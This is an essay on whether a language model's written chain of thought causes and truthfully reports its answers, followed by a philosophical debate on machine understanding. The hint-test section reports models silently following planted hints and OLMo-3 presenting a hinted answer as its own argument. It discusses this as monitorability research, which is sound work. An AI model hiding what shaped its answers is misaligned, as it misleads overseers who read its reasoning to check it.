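Suppose a model has to add 476 and 328, writing one digit at a time. If it answers straight away, it must begin with the 8 in 804. But 4 + 3 is only 7. There is a 1 to carry from the tens only because there is a 1 to carry from the units, so the model has to deal with all three columns before it writes anything. With written steps, it can take them in turn:

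1. 6 + 8 = 14, so write 4 and carry 1.
2. 7 + 2 + 1 = 10, so write 0 and carry 1.
3. 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, so the answer is 804.

Each line takes one small sum, and the next line can use the carried 1 because it is already in the text.

Addition doesn't strictly require this, since a network can work on several columns at once, as Claude 3.5 did with 36 and 59. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examines problems that do seem to require it. One is like keeping track of five cups while somebody shuffles them. Each shuffle acts on the result of the one before, and most experts believe, though nobody has proved, that a network with a fixed number of layers can't track arbitrarily long series of shuffles. Li and colleagues proved that a network that writes *T* intermediate steps can do any calculation that a circuit of *T* logic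 gates can. In their experiments, networks that wrote intermediate steps needed only a few layers for such problems, while networks that didn't needed many layers or failed.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that a chain of thought adds little to what a transformer can compute if the chain grows by only one step each time the problem doubles in length.

Written steps matter in practice too. Ward, Gould and Woodruff report in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that GPT-5.5 without a chain of thought correctly answers about half of the questions that take people three minutes, and that most progress since GPT-4 has come from written reasoning.

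A model can also learn to take the steps without writing them down. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) compared small networks on multiplying two four-digit numbers. A network trained only on questions and answers got less than 1% right. Another network started with examples that showed the working, such as 12 × 34 = 48 + 360 = 408. The researchers then removed a little more of the working at each stage of training until none was left, and this network got 100% right. It had learned to calculate the partial products internally and store them for later use.

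### Helping, causing and reporting

Better answers show that writing a chain of thought helps a model, but they don't show that the content of the text is the reason. Some people may do sums better when they hum, although the tune has nothing to do with the numbers. Even if the content does lead to the answer, the text may leave out something else that influenced the answer. A judge might work out her verdict by drafting an opinion and still not mention in it that her dislike of the defendant affected her decision.

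We therefore need separate evidence that the content of a chain of thought causes the answer, and that it accurately describes how the model reached that answer.

### Working from the wrong maze

To find out whether the content of a model's written reasoning has to make sense, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. They chose mazes because a program can check every step. A\*, a standard search method, explores promising squares first, and its record lists each square it considers. The researchers trained some models on 500,000 mazes with only the solutions, and others with both the solutions and the A\* records. For a third group, they paired each maze with its correct solution but the A\* record from a different maze.

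The table shows how often each model found a valid path.

| Training data | Mazes like those in training | Cave-like mazes with loops |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| Solutions and correct records | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Solutions and records from other mazes | 83.3% | 11.7% |

The model trained on shuffled records wrote a search record before each answer, but none of the records before its correct answers was valid for the maze it was solving. The same thing happened with a different kind of training maze, where training on shuffled records led to 89.1% correct answers and training on proper records led to 56.2%.

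The researchers then trained the models further by rewarding correct answers, which is also how developers train many large models to reason. After this training, the model that had learned from proper records improved from 56.2% to 89.1% on the second kind of maze, but the share of its correct answers that followed a valid record fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

It is not clear why irrelevant records help. Valmeekam and colleagues speculate that they work like an addition to the prompt that happens to improve the answer, whatever it means to a reader. *State over Tokens* (2025) similarly distinguishes what the tokens mean in English from the information they carry from one pass through the network to the next. Tokens can carry information that is not part of their English meaning, much as a knot in a handkerchief can remind you to buy milk.

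The experiment shows that text can improve answers without making sense as reasoning about the problem, but not that models ignore text that does make sense. When the researchers shuffled only some of the records, accuracy fell at first and recovered as they shuffled more. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. But if the models had never used the content of the records, it is hard to see why a few wrong ones would lower accuracy. Perhaps models learn to rely on records that are usually right and ignore those that are always wrong.

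Results from small maze-solvers may not apply to models that learned from human writing, where a conclusion usually has something to do with the sentences before it. But the researchers got largely similar results when they gave the same training to Qwen3 8B, a model that had already learned from ordinary text. They say only that these tokens need not have a meaning people can interpret. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), Kambhampati's group objects to calling the tokens thinking at all.

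### Thinking in dots

Text with no content can sometimes help a model answer correctly. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) gave models chains of equations to solve, such as finding 3*d* − 79 when *b* = 51 and *d* = 2*b* − 21. DeepSeek V3 got 31% of these problems right when it had to answer immediately, and 61% when the researchers put a row of dots or other filler before the answer.

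The model was using the dots to calculate, though a reader would have seen only the dots. The researchers found intermediate values like the 81 in the model's internal states at the dots. When they replaced those states with ones from a similar problem, the answer changed 35% of the time, and 6% of the time it became the answer to the other problem.

When the model instead wrote out its steps in words and numbers, each value appeared internally just before the model wrote it down. So on these problems, the written steps were a fairly good record of when the model worked out each value.

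However, extra room for calculation can't explain most of the benefit of a chain of thought. *Think Fast* (2026), the full paper by Ward's team, reports that filler had practically no effect when the researchers pooled results from all their tests. This makes sense because a filler dot is the same whatever the model has calculated. It gives the model more places to calculate, but it can't carry a result back to the first layer as a written "81" can.

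### Changing one step

Changing what a model has written is a more direct way to test whether the model uses it. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took chains of thought that had led to correct answers, inserted a mistake into one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. Most of their tests used Gemma-2-9B, a small model from 2024. The mistake led to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on school mathematics, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning problems. Because the kind of mistake had differed between subjects, they also tried changing numbers in hard arithmetic problems, and 64.5% of those changes led to wrong answers.

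Jia and Mu conclude that a model's written reasoning mostly doesn't affect its answers on easy problems but does on hard ones. The results for hard problems are good evidence that the content of the reasoning matters. The results for easy ones are harder to interpret, because a good reasoner shouldn't follow a mistake. If you found "3 + 4 = 9" in your notes, you would probably carry on with 7, but this wouldn't show that your notes were useless.

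Deleting a step has a similar problem. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) found that chains of thought are so repetitive that models can often recover the answer from the remaining steps.

Some of the text comes too late to affect the answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that a model's answer often settles in a single step, well before the reasoning ends. Stopping at that step shortened the text by up to 55% with almost no loss of accuracy. The remaining text may be padding, or it may be checking, which doesn't change an answer that was already right.

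### Do models mention the hint?

To test whether a chain of thought is a truthful report, researchers need to know something that influenced the answer, which they can arrange by adding a hint. *CRoS* (2026) describes a version in which researchers choose questions that a model answers correctly, add a hint that suggests a wrong answer, and pick out the cases where the model switches to it. The score is the proportion of those cases in which the chain of thought acknowledges the hint's influence. If the model switches in 50 cases and the chain of thought acknowledges the hint's influence in 20 of them, the score is 40%.

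In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues found low scores for two leading models of the time, 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. In *Lie to Me* (2026), Young tested 12 models with publicly available weights, using the same six types of hint. Scores ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's size affected its score less than who made it and how they trained it. Such scores are only approximate. In Young's study, three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall scores up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

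A model's final answer tends to reveal less than its chain of thought. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced the model and looked for words referring to the hint. In 55.4% of cases, these words appeared in the chain of thought but not in the answer, and in 11.8% they appeared in neither. A model can mention a hint without admitting to following it, so these figures don't measure honesty directly.

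Models may be less able to hide a hint's influence when they have to work the hint out. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. A simple hint gave the wrong answer in a label near the question, while a complex one gave a calculation whose result pointed to the wrong answer. All eleven models followed simple hints more often than chance would explain, often without disclosing it. With complex hints, undisclosed use of the hint fell close to the chance level for most models. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many complex hints but almost always disclosed it.

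This is what we would expect if models needed the text to do the calculation. But Dhoot and colleagues point out that a model might also be less inclined to follow a hint when it has to reason about it explicitly. They also found that models usually wrote out how they had worked out a hint, even when they could have done so without writing it down. A model that does this out of habit could stop after further training.

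Dhoot and colleagues also examined the model OLMo-3 at several stages of its training. At one stage, it often worked out the right answer, then wrote that the hint disagreed and that it was giving in. After the next stage, it followed hints less often, but when it did, it tended to write an argument for the suggested answer and present it as its own.

### Swinging cords and identical stockings

People do this too. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that we often can't observe what causes our judgements, and give a plausible explanation instead. One of their examples was a 1931 experiment that closely resembles the hint tests. Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung from the ceiling too far apart to reach at once. When they were stuck, he walked past and casually set one cord swinging. Many soon tied a weight to a cord and swung it like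 a pendulum, but fewer than a third said his hint had helped. One, a psychology professor, said he had pictured monkeys swinging through trees.

Nisbett and Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Forty percent chose the pair on the far right, and only 12% chose the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, almost everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

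Maier's participants were wrong about where their idea came from, but they had still solved the problem by thinking, so their reports count against their self-knowledge rather than their ability to think. By the same reasoning, a model that doesn't mention a hint may still have thought about the question. The omission would be evidence against thinking only if the model could think nowhere but in the text, and the experiment with dots shows that a good deal of computation can happen outside it.

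The comparison is limited because Maier's participants explained themselves afterwards, whereas a model writes its chain of thought before it answers, so forgetting can't be the reason it omits the hint. If the hint settled the answer, an argument that seems to lead to that answer didn't produce it and isn't evidence of how the model thinks. But this isn't evidence that the model doesn't think.

### Does reasoning require knowing why?

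Some philosophers think reasoning does require a kind of self-awareness. Suppose you believe that a bridge can hold nine tonnes and that your lorry weighs eleven. A blow to the head then makes you believe that the lorry can't cross safely. This new belief is correct, and your other beliefs support it, but you didn't infer it from them. According to Paul Boghossian, to infer it you must *take* your premises to support your conclusion and draw the conclusion for that reason. Millière and Buckner point out that on demanding accounts like this one, language models can't reason unless they have beliefs, and whether they do is disputed.

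A chain of thought may contain the sentence "The lorry is too heavy, so it can't cross", which seems to express that the model takes the lorry's weight to support the conclusion. The hint experiments show that a model can write such a sentence when something else determined its answer, so writing it isn't enough to meet Boghossian's condition. People can also write such sentences insincerely, but we have other grounds for thinking they often mean them.

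Boghossian's condition is hard to state precisely, even for human reasoning. If taking the premises to support the conclusion is just another belief, you seem to need a further inference to get from that belief to the conclusion, and then another, without end. Lewis Carroll described this regress in 1895. Many philosophers and cognitive scientists also think the condition is too strict, because it would exclude unconscious reasoning and most reasoning by animals.

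Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum offer a less demanding account of inference. They distinguish it from association, such as the habit of following "Curiosity killed the" with "cat". A bare inferential transition, as they call it, takes a system from some representations to another by a logical rule that applies in the same way whatever the representations are about. The representations must have parts arranged like those of a sentence, but the system doesn't have to know that it is following the rule or be able to report it.

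Networks can learn something close to this. Millière and Buckner describe one that learned to trace variables through short programs, such as finding *c* given *a* = 5, *b* = *a* and *c* = *b*. It first used shortcuts that depended on particular cases, then learned a procedure that worked whatever the variables were called. It isn't clear whether its internal states are enough like sentences to satisfy Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum. It also isn't clear whether large models trained on ordinary text reason this way consistently, since what they have learned about a subject can override the logic.

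Buckner's own account is even more inclusive. It allows reasoning to use mental maps or judgements of similarity, so an animal without language can reason about which route to take. A language model would count as reasoning if general procedures sensitive to the structure of a problem, rather than memorised responses, guided its internal steps.

On either of these less demanding accounts, reasoning doesn't require a truthful report. The maze-solver that wrote about the wrong maze wasn't reasoning about its own maze in the text, but it may have been doing so internally when it found the path. In other cases the text itself may be part of the reasoning. When Jia and Mu changed a number in a hard arithmetic problem, the model usually got a wrong answer, as we would expect if it was calculating with the changed number.

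## Should machines be judged by the standard used for people?

People judge whether a colleague understands a contract by what she says and does, without first examining her internal states or asking for an accurate record of how she reached each conclusion. Some philosophers think it is unfair to require more evidence from a machine. Whether they are right depends on why speech and behavior are good evidence of understanding in people.

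### Other minds

You can notice your own thoughts but not anyone else's, so how do you know that other people think? Philosophers call this the problem of other minds. Turing said that people deal with it by the polite convention that everyone thinks, but there are two well-known attempts to give a better answer.

One argument for believing that other people have minds relies on analogy. John Stuart Mill argued in 1865 that he knew from his own case how a change in his body led to a feeling, and how the feeling led to outward behaviour. Other people had bodies like his and behaved as he did, so he inferred that they had the feelings too. The usual objection is that he was generalising from a single case. The inference also depends on how closely the other being resembles you. It works well for another person, less well for an octopus, and hardly at all for a language model, which has neither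 the body nor the upbringing that accompanied thought in the only case you could check, your own.

The other is inference to the best explanation, which means accepting whatever explains the observations better than its rivals do. Suppose a neighbour looks at the sky, goes back indoors and comes out with an umbrella. You can explain this by assuming that she thinks it will rain and wants to stay dry. The same assumption lets you predict that she would leave the umbrella at home if you told her the forecast had changed. This reasoning doesn't involve brains, so it could apply to a Martian or a machine. But rival explanations may be better for a machine's behaviour than for your neighbour's.

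In 1980, Searle responded to what he called the other minds reply. The reply is that if you know only from their behaviour that other people understand Chinese, and a computer behaves the same way, you should accept that the computer understands Chinese too. Searle answered that he was asking what he attributed to people when he said they understood, not how he knew that they did. He thought the Chinese room showed that understanding couldn't just be running a program and producing the right output.

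That is a fair answer to someone who thinks the right behaviour guarantees understanding, but behaviour could still be evidence of it. A doctor who finds a fever in two patients should suspect an infection in both, unless she knows of a relevant difference between them.

### The case in *Nature*

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in *Nature* in February 2026, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argued that it does. Their main argument, quoted in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, is that we judge whether other people understand something by how they talk and which problems they can solve, without looking inside their heads. No single test is decisive, but evidence accumulates, and they think the same applies to machines.

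They sort the evidence into three tiers, which Erika Johnson of UC San Diego describes in an article about the comment. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is expert work, such as winning olympiad gold medals, solving PhD-level problems in several fields, and showing competent creative and practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. They judged that the best models had already reached the first two tiers. This was before the proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and other famous open problems later that year.

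The table shows how they answered some common objections.

| Objection | Answer |
|---|---|
| Models confidently state things that are false. | People also have false memories and biases. |
| Models need far more data than a child does. | A chess master who took ten years to get there plays as well as one who took a year. |
| Models act only when somebody prompts them. | An oracle that only answered questions could still be intelligent. |
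| Models have no bodies. | We would call an alien intelligent even if it spoke to us only by radio. |
| Models have no model of the world. | Having one only takes the ability to predict what would happen if things were different. |

How slowly a system learns is poor evidence about what it has learned. Elisa Freschi argued on Daily Nous that a child learns a language from very little data because she recognises patterns, while a model relies on the amount of data. But a network that learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, needed thousands of passes through its data and still ended up with a general method.

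On the same blog, Daniel Story pointed out a problem with the answer about bodies. The comment starts by defining general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do. Some of those tasks involve controlling a body, so it is odd to accuse critics of bias towards humans for including them.

Brian Leiter, a philosopher of law, made a different comparison in *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a post on his blog, Leiter Reports. He wrote that models decide legal cases more like law students than like judges. He thinks this is because they train on judges' written decisions, which leave out some of the judges' real reasons. This would be a good reason not to put a model on an appeals court, but it doesn't show that models fail to understand law, since law students understand a good deal of it.

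### Same answer, different process

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their letter to *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including ones they had never seen, but nobody concludes from this that pigeons can reason flexibly about people.

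They also describe a study in which language models rated the reliability of news sources. The models' verdicts often matched those of human evaluators, but when the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgment while the models gave confident answers. In *The Mimicry Trap*, the neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro reports that in the same study the models agreed with expert ratings 85–97% of the time, while non-experts did no better than chance.

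If Gilestro is right, the models used a different method from the public, and it worked better on this task. A different method is evidence against thought only if it works without thought, as Blockhead's does. Block made the same point by imagining Martians with minds very different from ours.

Quattrociocchi and his co-authors also discounted the few open mathematical problems that models had solved by early 2026, because the solutions mostly recombined existing techniques. The proofs that followed make this argument harder to defend.

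### Does the mechanism explain the behaviour away?

Vannacci (2026) raises a more radical objection in *AI and the human mind*, published in *Nature* in April 2026. Vannacci argues that we shouldn't compare people and language models by their outputs as if both were black boxes. We don't fully know how human minds work, so when we call a person intelligent, we have no other explanation for what she does. But people built language models, and we know that they work by statistically optimising the prediction of tokens. Vannacci thinks this is enough to explain their behaviour, so we don't need to suppose that they understand anything. To establish that a machine is intelligent, we would have to show that its known mechanism can't fully account for what it does.

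In *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, a longer version in Italian, he adds that a system can be too complex to follow step by step without being mysterious. Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) agree in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks* that neural networks are known mechanisms, and call treating them as black boxes "inappropriate at best".

Discovering what caused some behaviour can cancel its value as evidence. Suppose you ask a parrot what three and four make, and it says "seven". Out of 10,000 parrots, 100 can add, and 100 have a trainer who taught them this one answer. One parrot belongs to both groups, and no parrot outside them would answer correctly. Then 199 parrots would say "seven", and 100 of those can add, so there is about a 50% chance that yours can. If you then learn that a trainer taught your parrot the answer, the probability falls to 1%, because only one of the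 100 trained parrots can add. This is the same probability as before the parrot spoke.

Meeting the trainer gives us reason to doubt that the parrot can add, because the training would have produced the answer whether or not it could. A complete account of a person's neurons would also explain why she says "seven", but it wouldn't give us reason to doubt that she can add, because the activity of those neurons is how she adds.

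Vannacci's argument works only if token prediction is like the parrot's training. We know how a language model's designers arranged the calculation and what they trained it to do, but this doesn't tell us how the trained model predicts so well. It might have memorised the answer to a sum or learned to add. Leon Bergen (not the Bergen who ran the Turing tests) told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful" in building such capable systems. People designed these networks, as Guest and colleagues rightly say, but nobody chose the weights one by one.

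Vannacci's condition also excludes too much. Everything a machine does results from its mechanism, so no machine could meet the condition. If neuroscientists eventually explain how brains produce speech, people won't meet it either. Vannacci could reply that people would still count as intelligent because we got the concept of intelligence from them. But then something can be intelligent even if a mechanism explains everything it does, and he would need another reason to treat machines differently. His condition is much like Descartes's argument that people must have minds because no mechanism could explain their speech.

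### "Just predicting the next word"

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, describe the redescription fallacy as arguing that a system can't have some ability because we can describe what it does in simpler, less impressive terms. Applied to things other than language models, this reasoning would imply that a piano can't produce harmony because it is just hammers hitting strings, and that a brain can't think because it is just neurons firing. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) adds that one could describe people as "just being selected to pass on their genes". Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, point out that a hundred-dollar bill is just dyed linen and cotton.

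These descriptions are true, but they don't support the conclusion on their own. Millière and Buckner accept that such an argument can work if there is evidence that this kind of system couldn't have the ability. There is such evidence about ELIZA, because its rules show that it just rearranges the user's words. Saying that a language model "just predicts the next word" doesn't provide such evidence, because the model could predict what comes after "4,817 plus 2,266 is" by adding the numbers.

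A more careful sceptic might claim that word prediction fully explains everything a language model does. Cappelen and Dever ask whether "everything" includes understanding questions. If it does, the sceptic has admitted that models understand, and if not, the sceptic has assumed that they don't. This doesn't quite settle the matter, because the sceptic could say that word prediction explains which words appear on the screen, and leave open whether the model understands anything. But that explanation wouldn't show that the model lacks understanding, any more than explaining a person's speech by her neurons shows that she lacks it.

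### Wax fruit

The philosopher Tim Maudlin gave a better reason for treating people and machines differently in his reply on Daily Nous to the *Nature* comment. He can usually tell at a glance whether something in a grocery store was grown. But if he knew that many people had spent a lot of time making things that look like fruit, and that he might be looking at one of them, a glance would no longer be enough. An inference to the best explanation has to consider everything we know, including how a thing came about.

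Maudlin's worry is narrower than Vannacci's, and he is right about it. Training on human writing makes human-sounding sentences likely whether or not a model thinks. If a model writes "let me check" or says that it is worried about a deadline, this is weak evidence that it is checking or worrying, because people have often written such things. The worry applies much less to a correct proof that nobody had written before, because imitating how proofs sound is not enough to produce one.

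Maudlin doesn't think any performance would be enough to show that a machine is intelligent, because a large enough lookup table could match it. He accepts that such a table might have to be larger than the visible universe, but considers this irrelevant. He adds that language models prove an unintelligent system can produce mostly good output without being that large. This assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the question in dispute.

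Gilestro tests how much a model's history affects our judgment by imagining that the same model, with the same behaviour and internal states, arrived in a probe from another planet. Many people would think it more likely to be intelligent than the one we have. Maudlin also says he would more readily call a silicon alien intelligent, since it would presumably have evolved much as we did. Gilestro accepts that a system's history is evidence, but suggests that it adds little once we can test the system and look inside it.

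### Dennett's stockbroker

Daniel Dennett developed the best-known version of interpretationism, the view that whether something has beliefs depends on how well ascribing them explains its behaviour. He distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, you use the laws of physics. From the design stance, you assume it will work as its maker intended, so an alarm clock set for seven will ring at seven. From the intentional stance, you treat it as a rational agent, work out what it should believe and want in its situation, and expect it to act accordingly. You can predict that a chess program will take your queen if you leave it undefended, even though you can't calculate the program's next move from the voltages in the computer.

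Dennett held that anything whose behaviour we can reliably and extensively predict from the intentional stance really has beliefs and desires. In "True Believers" (1981), he argued that these are more than a convenient fiction for people who don't know enough physics. He imagined Martians who can predict everything people do from physics alone. They watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors and predict every movement of his fingers and vocal cords. But they don't realise that he could have placed the same order with countless other movements and words, with the same effect on the market. Dennett thought that they miss a real pattern, which you can see only if you know what the stockbroker wants.

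If Dennett is right, a language model could have beliefs even if we knew every detail of its mechanism, as long as its behaviour follows this kind of pattern. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether it does. They estimated a single hidden quantity from a model's outputs, interpreted it as a degree of belief, and tested whether it predicted the model's answers to new prompts. Someone who thinks it will almost certainly rain, for instance, should be willing to bet on it and should also advise you to take a coat. They found that it is useful to describe highly capable models as having beliefs, and that more capable models were generally more predictable in this way.

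Blockhead is a hard case for interpretationists. The best way to predict its replies is to ask what Aunt Bertha believes and wants, so it seems to have beliefs if she does. They can accept this conclusion, though few other people will. Or they can require the right kind of internal processing, but then being easy to interpret is no longer enough for having beliefs.

### From an answer to a mind

Cappelen and Dever argue that language models have minds without relying on interpretationism, functionalism or any other theory of mind. Their argument starts from the kind of thing that users say every day:

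1. ChatGPT understands our questions and answers them. If you ask for the capital of France, it tells you that it is Paris.
2. Anything that understands questions in English knows what English words mean.
3. Anything that reliably gives correct answers about a subject knows things about it, and so has beliefs about it.
4. Answering is an action. Anything that acts has intentions, and so has goals.
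5. Anything that chooses its actions and answers to suit its goals can reason.

"Going Whole Hog" concludes that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent. The paper presents each step of its argument as a reasonable inference rather than something true by definition. For example, seeing someone act is strong evidence that they intended to do something. The paper leaves consciousness out of the discussion.

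The argument depends mostly on its first step, where "answers" can mean two things. A departure board at a station answers the question of when your train leaves, but it doesn't understand the question. ChatGPT obviously answers questions in this sense, but the other steps don't follow from it. If answering a question requires understanding it, the other steps are plausible, but the first is no longer a simple observation. Cappelen and Dever argue that people who say ChatGPT understood them mean this literally, and are not speaking loosely or pretending. Even if that is right, these people could be mistaken, as some of ELIZA's users may have been.

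Someone who is certain that ChatGPT has no goals could also reverse the argument, accepting every step after the first and concluding that ChatGPT doesn't really answer questions.

### Is there one thinker, and who is it?

Interpretationists need behaviour that is consistent enough to interpret. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that there is strong evidence that language models have internal representations of the world. But having beliefs and desires also requires stable dispositions to act. Suppose a model says yes when asked "Should I sell my house?" and yes again when asked "Should I keep my house?" The best explanation is that it tends to agree with whatever the user suggests, not that it has an opinion about the house. Goldstein and Levinstein found that models' behaviour in games suggested planning to achieve goals, but considered the evidence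 inconclusive.

Some agents may be more consistent because they store their goals and plans as English sentences and consult them before acting. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that such agents can have beliefs and desires according to theories that define these by dispositions to think and behave. They might not have them according to psychofunctionalism, which requires a belief to play the same detailed role that psychologists find it plays in people.

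How consistent a model seems also depends on what we take the thinker to be. A reader of Leiter Reports objected that the *Nature* comment never defines the "it" whose intelligence is in question. The reader thought that the line between GPT-4 and GPT-5, or between your conversation and somebody else's, is a human convention, like the one that makes strips of green paper separate dollar bills. Someone replied that they had been assuming that language models exist now, whereas in 1926 they didn't. Something can certainly exist even when it is hard to count, like the trees in a grove of aspens that share their roots.

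If a machine thinks, the thinker could be at least three things: the model, one conversation, or the character the model is playing. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) is about the problem of choosing between them, which philosophers call individuation. If a model tells you it loves opera and tells me it hates it, either the model contradicts itself or two conversations disagree. Even one conversation may contain several characters, for example if you ask for a dialogue between a priest and an atheist. When GPT-4.5 passed as human by playing an introverted young person, the character may have claimed to be 19, but it would be strange to say the model believed it was 19.

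An interpretationist can attribute a belief or preference to whichever candidate makes the behaviour easiest to predict, and the best candidate may vary from case to case. A model will normally say that Paris is the capital of France in any conversation, so it makes sense to attribute that belief to the model. A taste for opera that appears in only one conversation belongs, at most, to that conversation or the character the model plays in it. Gilestro similarly distinguishes five things that people call language models, from networks that have only been pretrained to products with tools and memory. His strongest claims about intelligence apply only to the more complete systems.

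Chalmers takes a middle position in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Believing that it will rain and hoping that it will rain are propositional attitudes, or attitudes towards a claim. Chalmers proposes looking for "generalized propositional attitudes" in AI systems, which may not fit ordinary categories like belief and desire. Suppose a navigation program has an internal state that represents a bridge as closed and causes the program to choose another route. We can say what the state represents and how it affects the program's choices without deciding whether the program believes that the bridge is closed. Chalmers thinks this lets researchers avoid some of the debate about whether AI systems have minds. The approach doesn't settle that debate, but people on both sides can use it to study these systems together.

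### Do sceptics keep changing the test?

In 1773 Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in Boston, published a book of poems with a statement by eighteen prominent men that she had written them. According to Gilestro, Boston printers had refused to publish her because they didn't believe an African woman could have written the poems. Thomas Jefferson later wrote that religion had produced a Phillis Wheatley "but it could not produce a poet". Gilestro argues that no poem could have changed Jefferson's mind, because he had already decided what an African could be. He stresses that the wrongs done to enslaved people have no parallel in debates about AI, but he thinks some sceptics about machines reason as Jefferson did when they accept that a machine did something impressive and then call it mimicry.

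Gilestro proposes seven questions to ask about a sceptical argument. He considers a bad answer to any of the first three enough to show that something is wrong:

1. Could any evidence change the sceptic's mind?
2. Does the sceptic claim that something unobservable is missing?
3. Does the conclusion follow just from what kind of thing the system is?
4. Would the sceptic apply the same standard to people?
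5. Has the criterion changed since a machine met it?
6. Is the objection to how the system did something, rather than to what it did?
7. Does the sceptic count a machine's training against it, but not a person's education?

Each of the last four can be reasonable in a particular case, so they point to a problem only when someone relies on them all the time. For example, many people once believed that excellent chess required thought. In 1997 Deep Blue beat the world champion, largely by searching about 200 million positions a second. People who then changed their minds about chess were learning from the evidence. Block rejected the test in 1981, before machines passed it, so nobody can accuse him of changing it afterward.

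Critics also accuse supporters of machine intelligence of changing the standard. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors say that "artificial general intelligence" used to mean flexible competence in a wide range of environments, and that some people have weakened it to mean good scores on benchmarks. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) complains that the *Nature* comment slips from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence".

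Gilestro says that a fair sceptic should specify a test in advance. Somebody must be able to carry it out, and passing it must also count as evidence of intelligence in a person or an animal. Vannacci's condition isn't a fair test, because no machine could satisfy it. A sceptic would be setting a fair test by promising to accept that Claude understands its proof of the Riemann hypothesis if it can explain why the proof doesn't work for Davenport and Heilbronn's function.

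Some sceptics say that a machine could pass every such test and still lack "real" understanding. Gilestro replies that if real understanding makes no observable difference, inside the machine or outside it, then every observation is equally likely with or without it. By Bayes' rule, no observation could then change the probability that the machine has real understanding. He compares such understanding to phlogiston, a substance that chemists once used to explain burning and later found they didn't need. But this reply shows only that observation can't settle the question, and a sceptic might have another kind of argument.

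### An Aristotelian reply

The philosopher Edward Feser, who follows Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas, defends another kind of argument in "Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought" (2013). The argument comes from James Ross and uses an example from Saul Kripke. Kripke invented an operation, quaddition, that gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. If nobody has ever entered a number above 56 into a calculator, its answers so far fit quaddition as well as they fit addition.

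You could enter 60 + 70 and see whether you get 130, but there will always be another odd rule that differs from addition only for numbers nobody has tried. Feser argues that examining the circuits doesn't help either, because whether a strange result is a fault or part of the rule depends on what the designers intended. So no physical fact about the calculator makes it add rather than do something else. But when you add, you are definitely adding. Feser concludes that your thinking can't be a purely physical process, and that no machine can do it, however good its answers are.

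Feser also uses Aristotle's distinction between natural things and artefacts. If Tarzan makes a hammock from living vines, the vines naturally tend to grow, but they don't naturally tend to serve as a hammock. Tarzan gives them that purpose. Feser thinks a computer's calculations likewise get their purpose from us. This may be true, but the hammock still holds Tarzan up, so a thing can serve a purpose that somebody else gave it.

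Feser isn't changing the test to exclude language models, since Aristotle already held that the intellect has no bodily organ. But the argument about addition also applies to human brains, so anyone who accepts it has to accept, as Feser does, that human thought is partly immaterial. Its most doubtful premise is that we are definitely adding. Kripke used quaddition to argue that no fact about a person makes it true that they mean addition.

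You also can't use Feser's argument to tell which of the people around you think, because your neighbour, like a calculator, has done only a finite number of sums. To conclude that she adds and the calculator doesn't, you have to rely, as Mill did, on her being the same kind of creature as you.
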